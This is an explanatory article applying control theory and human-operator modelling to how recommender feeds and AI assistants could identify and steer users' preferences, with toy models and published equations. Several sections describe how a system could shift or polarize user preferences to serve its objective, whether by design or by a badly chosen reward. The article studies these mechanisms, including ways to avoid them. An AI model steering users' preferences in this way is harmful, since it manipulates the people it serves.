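# Can AI systems learn how human preferences change, and steer them?

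## What does it mean to identify and steer a person's preferences?

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person, such as videos, songs, news stories or products, from a collection too large to browse. It records how the person responds and uses that record to pick the next items. An AI assistant does much the same with replies. But what people watch and read changes them, so the record partly reflects the system's own earlier choices. Engineers use control theory to handle similar feedback loops in autopilots and chemical plants. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) applies this theory to recommenders and their users. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) likewise argues that designers should treat recommendation as a feedback-control problem as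 well as a prediction and ranking problem.

Suppose a user with a mild interest in woodworking happens to see a lot of woodworking clips in a video feed one week. On Monday the user watches about a third of each clip, and by Sunday watches nearly all of it and searches for more. Much the same happens with other users. After enough such weeks, a model fit to the logs will predict that a week of woodworking clips makes people want more of them. The feed can use the model to forecast next week's viewing, or to choose clips that are likely to increase it.

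### The vocabulary, applied to the feed

The *user state* is whatever inside a person determines how they respond next, such as interests, opinions, trust and satiation (having had enough of something for now). In the example, it is the interest in woodworking. The *input* is what the system does to the user at one step, here showing a clip. The *output* is what the system can measure, such as a click, a rating or the time spent watching. The *response dynamics* are the rule for how inputs change the user state over time.

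*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of such a rule. The state is the user's attention span, the input is the quality of a video and the output is watch time. At each step the attention span halves and then rises by the quality of the video, and watch time equals attention span times quality. After a long run of videos of quality 1, the attention span settles at 2, and one more such video produces 2 units of watch time. After a long run of videos of quality 0.5, it settles at 1, and the same good video produces only 1 unit, so anyone judging by watch time alone would think the video half as good.

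The feed and the user form a *closed loop* because the next clip depends on how long the user watched the last one. A feed that played a fixed schedule would still influence the user, but in open loop. The *time constant* measures how quickly the user responds. It is the time a response takes to get about 63% of the way to its final value. If regularly showing woodworking clips eventually adds ten minutes a day to the user's viewing, the time constant is how long the increase takes to reach about 6.3 minutes a day.

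*System identification* is the engineering discipline of building mathematical models of dynamic systems from observed inputs and outputs, as Ljung describes it in *Perspectives on System Identification*. Three properties determine what we can learn from these observations and what the inputs can achieve.

*Observability*, a concept Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960, concerns the hidden state. IEEE's *Observability* defines a system as observable if every distinct starting state produces a distinguishable series of outputs. Suppose a user is interested in woodworking and cooking, the two interests fade at the same rate, and the feed measures only their sum, through total watch time. A user with interests of 0.3 in woodworking and 0.1 in cooking then leaves the same record as a user with 0.1 and 0.3, whatever the feed shows them. The state is partly unobservable, and a second measurement, such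 as watch time per topic, would fix that.

A parameter of the rule is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, call a quantity identifiable if the probability distribution of the data determines it uniquely. Suppose one user's interest changes a lot with each clip but has little effect on watch time, while another user's interest changes a little but has a large effect. If the product of the two effects is the same for both users, they leave the same kind of log, and more clips would not tell them apart. Watch time can show how much a clip changes later watch time, but not how far the interest itself moved on its own scale, unless someone adds an assumption or a different measurement.

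*Controllability* concerns how far inputs can change a system's state. Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Arlington call a system "reachable" if its inputs can drive any initial state to any desired final state. This definition allows inputs of any size, but a feed's inputs are limited because a clip can only be so compelling. With bounded inputs, the useful notion is the *reachable set*, the states that the available clips can bring about.

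### A toy model

One small model puts numbers on these terms:

x(t+1) = 0.98 x(t) + 0.01 u(t)

y(t) = x(t) + noise with a standard deviation of 0.2

Here t counts interactions, and x is the user's interest in woodworking, with 0 as their ordinary level. The input u represents the clip on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is the most enticing woodworking clip available, 0 is an unrelated clip, and −1 is a clip that puts the user off woodworking as strongly as any clip can. The output y is the feed's measurement of that interest, computed from watch time.

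- The 0.98 is memory. After each clip the user keeps 98% of any departure from the ordinary level, which gives a time constant of about 50 interactions. For somebody who watches 50 clips in an evening, that is one evening. For somebody who consults an assistant twice a day, it is nearly a month.
- The 0.01 is the push. The strongest clip moves the interest by one hundredth of a unit. To lift it from 0 to 0.3 in one step would take an input of 30, thirty times the strongest clip there is.
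- The 0.2 is everything else that affects watch time on a given occasion: tiredness, a phone call, a dull presenter. It is twenty times the largest push, so the feed needs many clips to measure its own effect.

A week of 20 strong woodworking clips a day raises the interest from 0 to 0.47, close to the limit of 0.5 it would approach if the clips continued forever. A week of unrelated clips then lowers it to 0.03. In the model, interest always fades this way, though real tastes may not.

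The toy model's numbers are made up for illustration, but its rule has the same form as one that De Pasquale and colleagues use, x(t+1) = (1 − α) x(t) + α r(t). In their rule, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of the old opinion x(t) and the stance r(t) of the recommended item. The two rules are identical if α is 0.02, x and r are measured from the midpoint of their 0-to-1 scale, and u is twice r.

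### Behaviour, belief and preference

The equations would be the same whether x were an interest, a habit of opening the app, or the user's confidence that handmade furniture lasts longer. Published models are often imprecise about this. In the rule of De Pasquale and colleagues, x is a user's "level of interest or agreement" with a topic, which combines a want and a belief in one number. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, the state is what a person consumes, such as hours streamed in each category of video, so their results describe behaviour but don't identify what causes it.

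Behaviour is what a person does, belief is what they take to be true, and preference is which of two things they would rather have. Many economists have treated preferences as nothing more than patterns in choices. On that view, a lasting change in what someone clicks on is a change in preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections. First, people have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as which lottery prize to win. Second, many choices, such as what to study, depend on what a person believes the options will lead to as well as on what they want.

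The role of belief matters a great deal for recommenders because they constantly supply information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities. If they stop believing this, they may stop preferring the toothpaste while still wanting healthy teeth just as much. This is best counted as a change of belief. A *preference shift*, in the sense relevant here, would be a change in how much the person cares about healthy teeth.

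The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in information, prices and income, can explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. This seems too strong as a general account, since a child can outgrow a favourite game without learning anything new about it. But the argument is still useful because it offers another explanation to rule out before concluding that a feed changed what people want: they may only have learned something from it.

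The preferences of the user who watches woodworking clips to the end may have shifted, but the log of watch times would look the same under several other explanations. The feed may have stopped showing cooking clips, leaving woodworking as the best option. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that the options open to users restrict their behaviour, and so confound what anyone can infer from it. Something outside the platform may also have influenced the user. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rise in the price of Bitcoin, which leads many users to watch cryptocurrency videos whatever the platform recommends. The user may have discovered that the clips show how to mend a wobbling table, which is a change of belief. Or the user may be watching without much wanting to.

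People often watch things they don't want to watch, and a body of research studies this behavior. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags in the house. Because the bags empty quickly, the pantry orders larger ones. It predicts what the owner will eat very well, but the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite a real audit of Facebook, which found that the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued those posts just as much. They attribute the gap to quick, automatic clicking.

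In their view, more data of the same kind does not close such a gap. Sonar can turn echoes into distances only because physicists know how sound travels in water, and inferring a state of mind from clicks likewise requires a theory of how that state leads to a click. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation cannot reveal both what a person prefers and how rational the person is unless the observer adds normative assumptions. Asking people helps, but their answers vary with the wording of the question, and some people do not answer honestly.

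A better test is to show the user a mixed menu again. If the user watched only because the menu offered little else, the extra viewing should drop on the first mixed page. If the user's interests had changed, the toy model implies that the extra viewing would fade over about 50 interactions. A mindless habit might fade just as slowly, so the test should also include questions for the user.

Behaviour and preference are also hard to separate over time. Franklin and colleagues stress that each causes the other, and that behaviour often comes first. For example, a user who watches woodworking videos only because there is nothing better to watch may take up the craft and care about it a few weeks later.

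### Predicting a user, predicting a change and causing one

Recommender engineers have mostly tried to predict users' behavior, such as how long a given person will watch a given clip. In the toy model, a feed can do this about as well as possible without modeling its own influence on the user. If it tracks the user's current interest accurately, its forecast of the next reading will have a typical error of 0.2, because of the noise. Leaving out the push from the latest clip raises that error to about 0.20025. Even if the feed's model had the sign of its influence wrong, its accuracy would hardly change.

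Predicting how the user will *change* is a separate task, and identification requires it. Starting from 0, fifty of the strongest woodworking clips raise the interest to about 0.32, and fifty of the most off-putting ones lower it to about −0.32. Forecasting that difference requires knowing both the 0.98 and the 0.01. Cheng and colleagues define a similar quantity, the "steerability of consumption", as the difference in average consumption at the next step if the platform took one action instead of another. In the toy model, the corresponding difference in interest between the weakest and the strongest input is 0.02. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, attempt the longer forecast. They train a model on past interactions and use it to estimate how users would change under a recommender that has not been deployed.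 This worked in simulation, where the true preferences were available for comparison. A difficulty peculiar to this problem is that the system has to recommend something to observe a user's taste, and *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) notes that the recommendation itself alters the taste.

Being able to bring about a chosen change differs from knowing how inputs affect a user, because it requires strong enough inputs. If the push were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, a feed could estimate it accurately to six decimal places and still never move the interest by more than 0.005. *Steering* means choosing inputs so that the user state moves toward a value that serves the system's objective. A system can learn to do this by trial and error, without an explicit model of the user.

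Neither the software nor the people who run it need to intend any of this. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a shop whose recommender shifts customers' preferences to raise sales because somebody chose the reward badly or tested too little. It also covers operators who do this on purpose, for money or politics. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse an algorithm that treats preferences as fixed and tries to learn them. Their simulated users drift toward whatever it recommends, so the algorithm changes the tastes it is trying to measure. It can also polarize users when it relies heavily on what it has already learned and explores little. The drift is an assumption of their model, but the result shows that an algorithm can influence preferences without representing that influence.

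The rule that De Pasquale and colleagues use to illustrate polarization is simpler still. It shows each user the strongest item on whichever side the user already leans. In the toy model, if two users start at 0.01 and −0.01, a difference far too small to see through the noise in a single reading, and the feed gets the direction of each lean right, they reach about 0.32 and −0.32 after fifty clips. The rule only matches clips to current interests and has no target for either user, but an operator trying to drive them as far apart as possible would choose exactly the same clips.

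## What did engineers learn from modelling human pilots and drivers?

Engineers began fitting dynamic models to people in feedback loops during the Second World War, when new weapons needed human operators to track moving targets. They later modelled pilots and drivers. Although these people steer the system, whereas a feed may steer its user, the identification problem is similar because the modeller has to infer how a person responds from records of what the person saw and did.

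In an early aeronautical report, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan considered the rules a pilot might follow too numerous for a general analysis. They pointed out that a pilot who follows one set of rules in one aircraft will change them in the next (cited in McRuer and Krendel, 1974, *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*).

The electrical engineer Arnold Tustin tried anyway, with gunners who turned a power-driven gun to follow a target. He hoped that their movements would depend roughly linearly on the aiming error, because engineers already had a good theory of linear servomechanisms (motors that follow a command automatically). He split the gunners' response into two parts. The *describing function* is the linear rule that best relates a person's movement to the error, and the *remnant* is the rest of the movement.

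Flight researchers then studied a very simple task. A screen shows only the error, the gap between a wandering target and the machine's output, and the pilot moves a stick to keep the error at zero. McRuer and Krendel show traces from an instructor pilot doing this with a machine whose velocity depended on the stick's position. The stick trace looked like the error trace, rescaled and delayed by 0.14 seconds, with a few tiny wiggles added, which are the remnant.

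### The crossover model

Crowley and Skan were right that pilots change their rules. When the stick set the machine's acceleration instead of its velocity, the same pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. When the machine's output copied the stick, another subject moved the stick in proportion to the accumulated error.

The table below gives these rules in engineers' notation. Dividing by s means accumulating over time, multiplying by s means taking the rate of change, and e^(−Ts) is a delay of T seconds. K_c is the machine's sensitivity and K_p is the person's.

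| What the stick sets | Machine | Person | Machine × person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | K_c | K_p e^(−Ts) / s | K_p K_c e^(−Ts) / s |
| Velocity | K_c / s | K_p e^(−Ts) | K_p K_c e^(−Ts) / s |
| Acceleration | K_c / s² | K_p s e^(−Ts) | K_p K_c e^(−Ts) / s |

The person's rule differs in every row, but the product has the same form. This is the *crossover model* of the aerospace engineer Duane McRuer. For a sine wave of frequency ω, in radians per second, s becomes jω, where j is the square root of −1. Writing ω_c for K_p K_c, the model is

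Y_p(jω) Y_c(jω) ≈ ω_c e^(−jωT) / (jω)

where Y_p is the person and Y_c is the machine. The right-hand side has size ω_c/ω, which equals 1 when ω = ω_c, the *crossover frequency*. The person and machine together correct errors well below this frequency and barely correct them above it. The model is accurate only near crossover, but that is the region that largely determines whether the loop is stable.

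A correction has to arrive before the error reverses. Dividing by jω delays a sine wave by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, and the reaction delay adds another ωT radians. If the total lag reaches 180 degrees at the crossover frequency, each correction arrives half a cycle late and adds to the error it should remove. The *phase margin* is the lag still to spare at crossover:

phase margin = π/2 − ω_c T

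Suppose ω_c is 4 radians per second and T is 0.2 seconds. Then ω_c T is 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, which leaves a margin of about 44 degrees. If the pilot responds more strongly, ω_c rises, and the margin reaches zero when ω_c = (π/2)/0.2, or about 7.9 radians per second. The loop then oscillates indefinitely with a period of 0.8 seconds, four times the delay.

A cautious pilot could avoid this by responding weakly, but would then track badly. McRuer and Krendel derive that the mean squared error divided by the target's mean square is approximately one third of (ω_i/ω_c)², where ω_i is the highest frequency in the target's motion. With ω_i at 1 and ω_c at 4, the typical error is about 14% of the target's typical movement. Halving ω_c would double that error.

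Trained people settle on a compromise. In experiments that McRuer and Krendel report, ω_c was 4.75 radians per second and T was 0.18 seconds for the velocity machine. For the acceleration machine, ω_c was 3.25 radians per second and T was 0.33 seconds. The formula gives margins of about 41 degrees for the velocity machine and 29 degrees for the acceleration machine.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

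Sometimes the compromise fails, and a pilot's own corrections produce an oscillation that persists or grows. Engineers call this a *pilot-induced oscillation*. In the example above, an aircraft that adds 0.2 seconds of delay would make the loop unstable even if the pilot changed nothing. Doubling the stick's sensitivity would also make it unstable, because ω_c would rise from 4 to 8. Pilots normally compensate for a more sensitive stick by moving it less, but they need time to notice the difference.

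In January 1974, a prototype of the F-16 fighter began to oscillate in this way during a high-speed taxi test and swerved off the runway. The pilot chose to take off and landed safely six minutes later. The developers then lowered the roll gain in the flight computer, which corresponds to lowering K_c in the model.

The NASA survey *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior* attributes severe oscillations to an interaction between the aircraft's dynamics, the pilot's behaviour and a triggering event. The fault shouldn't be assigned to the pilot or the aircraft alone, since each may behave well when paired with another. Triggers are hard to foresee. In *A Theoretical Basis for Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling*, Bachelder and Aponso write that no reliable quantitative method predicts how likely such episodes are, even though engineers have had pilot models for decades.

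### The operator as an optimal controller

The crossover model describes how the operator and vehicle behave together. Kleinman, Baron and Levison tried to derive that behaviour with their *optimal control model*, which assumes that a trained operator performs as well as human limitations allow.

The modelled operator sees the display late and with noise. A Kalman filter, which is a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, estimates what the machine was doing, and a predictor extrapolates from there to the present. The operator then moves the stick so as to minimize a long-run average cost. Ivancevic and Jovanovic (2009), in *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control*, give a version that, for a single display and a single stick, amounts to

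J = E[ q y² + r u² + g (du/dt)² ]

Here y is the displayed error, u is the stick's position and du/dt is its speed. The weights q, r and g express how much the operator cares about accuracy, effort and smoothness. *Modified optimal control pilot model for computer-aided design and analysis* lists two further features: limited attention and thresholds below which the operator perceives nothing.

The filter and the best stick movements both depend on the machine's equations, so an engineer can enter the equations for a new machine and get a new simulated operator without further fitting. This is an advantage over a table of rules for different machines.

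The drawback is that an analyst can adjust so many parameters. Multiplying q, r and g by the same number leaves the best stick movement unchanged, so tracking data can reveal at most their ratios. Baron's *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control Model* presents results that support the optimal control model. But Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) argue in *Manual Control Cybernetics* that such models have too many parameters for experiments to validate them.

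This is a version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about inferring preferences from behaviour. It is easier for researchers who study pilots, because they set the subject's goal, which is to keep the error small. *A control theory model for human decision making* extends the same ideas of noisy observation, estimation and prediction to decision tasks, which are closer to what users do. But in a laboratory, the experimenter sets the goal of a decision task too.

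### How engineers identify an operator

The target usually moves as a sum of sine waves. With enough waves, the motion looks random, so the subject cannot anticipate it. The experimenter picks frequencies so that each wave completes a whole number of cycles in each run. Any stick movement at other frequencies must then come from the remnant.

The target also protects against a serious mistake. If it stands still and the only movement comes from the person's own wiggles, the error on the screen is minus the machine's output, so e = −Y_c c, where c is the stick movement. Dividing c by e to estimate the person's rule then gives −1/Y_c, which describes only the machine. McRuer and Krendel warn that estimates drift toward this wrong answer whenever the remnant outweighs the effect of the target. Comparing the records of c and e with the target, which the person did not cause, avoids the problem.

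In *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior* (2023), Rabiee, Mousavi and colleagues had 44 people use a small steering wheel to keep an object on a moving line, in 40 trials of 60 seconds each over a week. The line's motion combined 30 sine waves between 0 and 0.5 cycles per second, with new random phases in every trial. For each person and trial, the researchers fitted one rule for reacting to the error and another for anticipating the line, each with its own delay. The two rules, including their delays, have nine parameters in total, which the researchers fitted to the measured response at 30 frequencies.

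Engineers often judge such a model by the *variance accounted for*, the share of the variance in the person's output that the model reproduces. If the remnant's standard deviation is half that of the whole stick record, the linear part accounts for 75% of the variance. A model can score well and still have the wrong parameters.

In *Fractional Order Modeling of Human Operator Behavior with Second Order Controlled Plant*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2016) fitted models with two, three and five parameters to one tracking record. The root mean squared errors were all small (0.0018, 0.0012 and 0.0024), but the estimated human delays were 0.014, 0.117 and 0.006 seconds. McRuer and Krendel had estimated a delay of 0.16 seconds for the same kind of machine by matching traces by eye.

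Because the three-parameter model had the smallest error, Huang and colleagues conclude that it describes human operators best. But the five-parameter model includes the two-parameter one as a limiting case, so its best fit cannot be worse than the two-parameter model's. Its larger error suggests that the search stopped before finding that best fit, which makes the comparison unreliable.

### Operators who change

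All of these methods work best when the person has stopped learning. In the study by Rabiee and colleagues, subjects who could not see where the line was going next had an average error of 1.11 over the first five trials, compared with about 0.96 if they had left the wheel alone. By trial 40 they did only 6% better than leaving it alone, whereas groups who saw 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds ahead did 49%, 57% and 54% better. Errors changed little after about trial 20. The averages leave out trials in which the object went off the screen, which happened in 68 of the 440 trials without preview, so they understate that group's error in particular.

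Adapting to a new machine can be much faster than learning a task from scratch. Mulder and colleagues describe an experiment in which, about 40 seconds into a run, the machine switched from behaving roughly like the velocity machine to behaving more like the acceleration machine. They used a Kalman filter to track two of the operator's gains from moment to moment. As theory predicts, the response to the error fell and the response to its rate of change rose. But the gains differed considerably between the three runs, sometimes changed when the machine had not, and lagged behind the theoretical optimum. These results were preliminary, and they show how hard it is to distinguish adaptation from ordinary variation in such a short record.

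Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) present a theoretical model of pilot adaptation in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*. Their simulated pilot is not given the machine's equations and adjusts its own gains until pilot and machine together behave like the crossover model. They prove that the remaining difference between the pair's behavior and the crossover model goes to zero if the reaction delay is short enough. The proof concerns the end result of adaptation, and real pilots may reach it in a different way.

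They also fitted curves to older data on how the crossover frequency depends on the task. The curve for the velocity machine is ω_c = 4.3 + 0.14 ω_i. When the target moves at up to ω_i = 2.5 radians per second, the crossover frequency is about 4.7 on this curve and about 3.2 on the curve for the acceleration machine. So the same kind of person has different parameters on different machines.

How people respond also depends on the setting. Mulder and colleagues report a study in which seven pilots performed the same roll-tracking task in a real aircraft and in a simulator. The pilots responded less strongly in flight, even when the simulator reproduced the roll motion in full. When a target is predictable, people start to anticipate it, and the delay in that part of their response falls to nearly zero. Drivers do something similar when they look at the road ahead. Mulder and colleagues complain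 that the field's accepted models cover only trained people reacting to unpredictable errors, which they regard as the exception in real life.

Engineers mainly learned that a fitted model describes a person together with a particular machine. Suppose an engineer fits the rule K_p e^(−Ts) to a pilot on the velocity machine, then uses it to predict how the pilot will do on the acceleration machine. The product of the pilot's rule and the machine's response is now K_p K_c e^(−Ts) / s². Dividing by s² already adds 180 degrees of lag, which is the limit for stability, so any delay makes the loop unstable, however gently the pilot responds. By this model, nobody could control the acceleration machine, but trained pilots do so routinely because they switch to a different rule.

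### Does the analogy extend to preferences?

Pilots and drivers were easy to model because the experimenter chose the input, the person responded within seconds, the model needed only a few parameters, and everyone knew the goal. A recommendation feed or an AI assistant has some of these advantages when modelling its users.

A feed chooses what it shows the user, and it makes far more of these choices than any laboratory. But it normally bases each choice on what the user just did, which recreates the problem of the motionless target with the roles swapped. If most of the variation in what a feed shows comes from its own reactions to the user, a naive estimate of the user's response will partly describe the feed's ranking rule. A feed can avoid this by filling some slots at random or on a fixed schedule. An assistant has less room to vary what it shows, because the user picks the subject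 and the reply has to address it.

A user's click or reply comes quickly, but changes in interests may take much longer. In the crossover example, the loop responds with a time constant of roughly 1/ω_c, or 0.25 seconds, so a 60-second run contains 240 time constants. The user in the previous section's toy model has a time constant of 50 interactions, so 240 time constants would take 12,000 interactions. That is 240 evenings for somebody who watches 50 clips an evening, and more than 16 years for somebody who consults an assistant twice a day. Identification may not need a record that long, but how the user responds may drift over even a fraction of that time.

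The signal is also weaker. If the toy feed chose at random between the most enticing and the most off-putting clip at every step, its choices would account for only about 6% of the variance in its readings. Showing clips in blocks of one kind would raise that share considerably, but each block would have to last for many interactions.

The toy model has only two parameters, the memory and the push, but it covers only one topic. With 100 topics that can affect one another, the memory alone could have 10,000 parameters. A platform can estimate these by pooling data from many users, but the estimates will then partly be averages over people who differ.

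One reason two parameters were enough for pilots is that the task itself makes pilots alike, since a pilot who strays far from the crossover form loses control of the machine. McRuer and Krendel report that a pilot's behaviour varied little from run to run near the crossover frequency, but varied a lot at low frequencies, where it hardly affected performance. They describe these low-frequency habits as personal style. Nothing comparable forces users who watch woodworking clips to respond alike, so their tastes may vary more like pilots' low-frequency habits.

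The main weakness of the analogy is that the engineers knew the operator's goal. In the optimal control model, the stick movement is behaviour, the operator's understanding of the machine is belief, and the weights q, r and g are preferences. Experimenters varied the machine and observed how behaviour and belief adjusted, while their instructions kept preferences roughly fixed. The experiments are good evidence that engineers can model how people pursue a goal, but they offer almost no evidence about how a goal changes, because a subject who stopped caring about the error would have counted as a failure of the experiment.

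Adaptation probably does carry over to people using feeds. Users learn what a feed tends to show them, and some react on purpose, for example by avoiding a click that would bring more of the same. A model fitted under one ranking rule then describes how those users behave under that rule. A platform that switches to a new rule to exploit the model repeats the mistake of the engineer who applied a pilot's rule from the velocity machine to the acceleration machine. The error may be smaller, but it would arise as soon as the platform started to rely on the model.

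## Which models describe how preferences respond to what people are shown?

Nobody has found an equivalent of the crossover model that describes preferences. Modeling how a user's preferences respond to what they see therefore requires choosing an equation first, and the published equations make different predictions about what happens when a person sees the same kind of clip repeatedly.

### People who average what they see

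In the simplest family of models, people move part of the way toward whatever they see. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen modelled a group whose members repeatedly average one another's opinions while staying partly attached to their own first opinion. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, add a recommender as one more member of the group, with a position u between 0 and 1:

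x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + Λ x(0)

Here x lists everybody's opinions. A, B and Λ hold the weights that each person gives to other people, to the recommender and to their own first opinion, and each person's weights add up to 1. The weight on the first opinion stays constant, which limits how far the recommender can move anyone. Somebody who gives no weight to other people, and half as much to the recommender as to their own first opinion, moves at most a third of the way to the recommender's position. The recommender can also shift people who never use it, through friends who do. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* extends the model to several linked topics and computes optimal recommendations for it, so far only in numerical examples.

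Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, study a single user of a news aggregator:

o(t+1) = α o(0) + β o(t) + γ p(t)

The opinion o lies between −1 and 1, each article takes a position p of either +1 or −1, and the three weights add up to 1. The toy model from the first section has the same kind of user, with a starting opinion of 0, α and γ set to 0.01, and β set to 0.98, but its clips can also take positions between −1 and +1. The user clicks with probability ½ + ½ o p, so they click more often on articles they agree with. The aggregator shows the side with the higher click rate so far 95% of the time and the other side 5% of the time.

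Suppose a user's opinion starts at 0.3, with α = 0.2, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.1. If positive articles take the lead in clicks, the opinion averages 0.5 in the long run. If a few chance clicks put negative articles ahead early on, the opinion can settle around −0.1, where negative articles do attract more clicks. Only users who start beyond 0.45 in either direction are sure to stay on their own side. The aggregator can reduce its influence by choosing more articles at random, but this loses clicks. For a user who starts at 0, halving the shift in opinion loses three quarters of the clicks that personalization added.

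Psychologists have a related idea, the *mere-exposure effect*, which is that people tend to like things more after encountering them more often. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, write it as

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ (v(t) − π(t))

where π is a list of the user's tastes for various features and v is a list of the item's features. This is averaging without any attachment to a first opinion. If the feed keeps repeating one item, the user's tastes end up matching it, even if the user disliked it to begin with.

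### Tastes that reinforce themselves

People may instead react according to what they already think, moving toward things they like and away from things they dislike. Researchers call this *biased assimilation*. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern represent the user's preferences p and each item q as arrows of length 1. The user's rating of an item is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for complete dislike. After each item, the preferences become

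p(t) + η (p(t)·q(t)) q(t), rescaled to length 1

where η measures how impressionable the user is. When the rating is positive, the added term pulls p toward the item. When it is negative, the same term pushes p away.

If the feed repeats one item that the user likes, the tangent of the angle between the user and item vectors shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time, so the rating climbs toward 1. Keeping one user satisfied is therefore nearly trivial. With η = 0.1 and a first rating of 0.3, the total shortfall from perfect ratings is about 8.5, no matter how many thousands of clips the feed shows. Starting with an item the user likes more would lower that total, but repeating any item the user likes even slightly will eventually bring the rating close to 1.

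The feed doesn't need to know in advance what the user likes. Dean and Morgenstern give it one item the user likes and one the user dislikes, without telling it which is which. It shows one of them for a while and adds up the noisy ratings. If the total is positive, it shows that item forever; otherwise it switches to the other. The expected shortfall then grows only with the logarithm of the number of interactions, because the system only has to learn which item the user likes, and the user's tastes adjust to that item. If a feed gives every user the item nearest their tastes, the tastes of users who started near the same item also converge, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

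They then aim instead to keep the user's preferences where they were. The ideal item would match those original preferences exactly, but a finite catalogue may not contain one. Showing the closest item repeatedly fails because the user's preferences shift toward that item and don't return to where they started.

Their solution is to choose at random among several items, so that the pulls cancel. Suppose the user's tastes lie midway between clips about hand tools and clips about restoring furniture, 30 degrees from each. Repeating the hand-tool clips would eventually turn the user's preferences by 30 degrees. If a coin toss decides each clip, the user is pulled equally both ways, and a user who drifts to one side is, on average, pulled back to the middle. This works because the two kinds of clip overlap. If they were at right angles, the average pull would be zero everywhere, and nothing would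 correct a drift.

In general, the algorithm picks probabilities α₁, α₂ and so on for the items so that the original preferences p(0) are the leading eigenvector of the matrix

Σ = α₁ q₁q₁ᵀ + α₂ q₂q₂ᵀ + …

which is the direction in which the average update stretches preferences the most, and therefore the direction in which they settle.

Keeping a user's preferences fixed requires much more knowledge than keeping ratings high. The algorithm needs all of the user's initial preferences, p(0), whereas the rating maximizer needed only one sign. It also needs the features of every item, and a catalogue with suitable items on all sides of the user. Dean and Morgenstern prove that, even though every recommendation changes the user's preferences, noiseless ratings determine p(0) at least locally if the recommended items together cover every feature. They leave a method for noisy ratings to future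 work.

The guarantee also depends on users becoming less impressionable over time, with η falling as 1/(t+s) for some constant s. If η stays constant, the preferences of a user who sees random items keep fluctuating. Even with falling η, the proved bound on the drift is uninformative until t is about 29 times s, when the user is only about a thirtieth as impressionable as at the start. The method may work much sooner, but the proof does not show that it does.

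### Boredom, surprise and returning to normal

None of these models lets anybody get bored. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each kind of item a satiation level s, which rises when the feed shows that kind and fades when it does not:

s(t+1) = γ (s(t) + u(t))

enjoyment = b − λ s(t)

The input u is 1 if the feed shows the item and 0 if not, γ is the share of satiation that persists, and λ is how much satiation reduces the user's enjoyment. The full model also includes noise. The underlying liking b never changes, so a drop in enjoyment reflects a change in the user's state, not in their preferences.

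Liu and colleagues prove that the best schedule rotates through the items when they all have the same parameters. In that case, a feed that always picks what the user would enjoy most at that moment also rotates through them, without estimating anything. When the items differ, a schedule can do better by holding back a favourite so that the user's enjoyment of it recovers.

Curmei and colleagues formalize two more psychological effects. In their version of *operant conditioning*, or learning from reward and punishment, a user's tastes respond to surprise, the gap between the latest rating and an average of earlier ones in which older ratings count less. Tastes move toward an item after a pleasant surprise and away from it after an unpleasant one. When their simulated feed repeated an item, ratings rose until expectations caught up, then a slight disappointment made them collapse, and later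 the cycle began again. Curmei and colleagues know of no such oscillation in psychology, so they suggest the equation may be wrong.

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after good or bad events. They write it as

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ (π̄ − π(t))

where π̄ is the user's baseline. The equation has no input, so if it were the whole truth, no feed could steer anyone.

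### Twenty woodworking clips

Suppose a user currently rates woodworking clips at 0.3, and the feed shows 20 of them in a row. The user then stays off the app for 20 steps. For hedonic adaptation, suppose also that the user's baseline is 0.1, and that a recent visit to a friend's workshop has temporarily raised the rating above that baseline.

| Model and illustrative settings | Start | After 5 clips | After 20 clips | After the break |
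|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation (η = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Satiation (b = 0.3, γ = 0.8, λ = 0.05) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Hedonic adaptation (baseline 0.1, γ = 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

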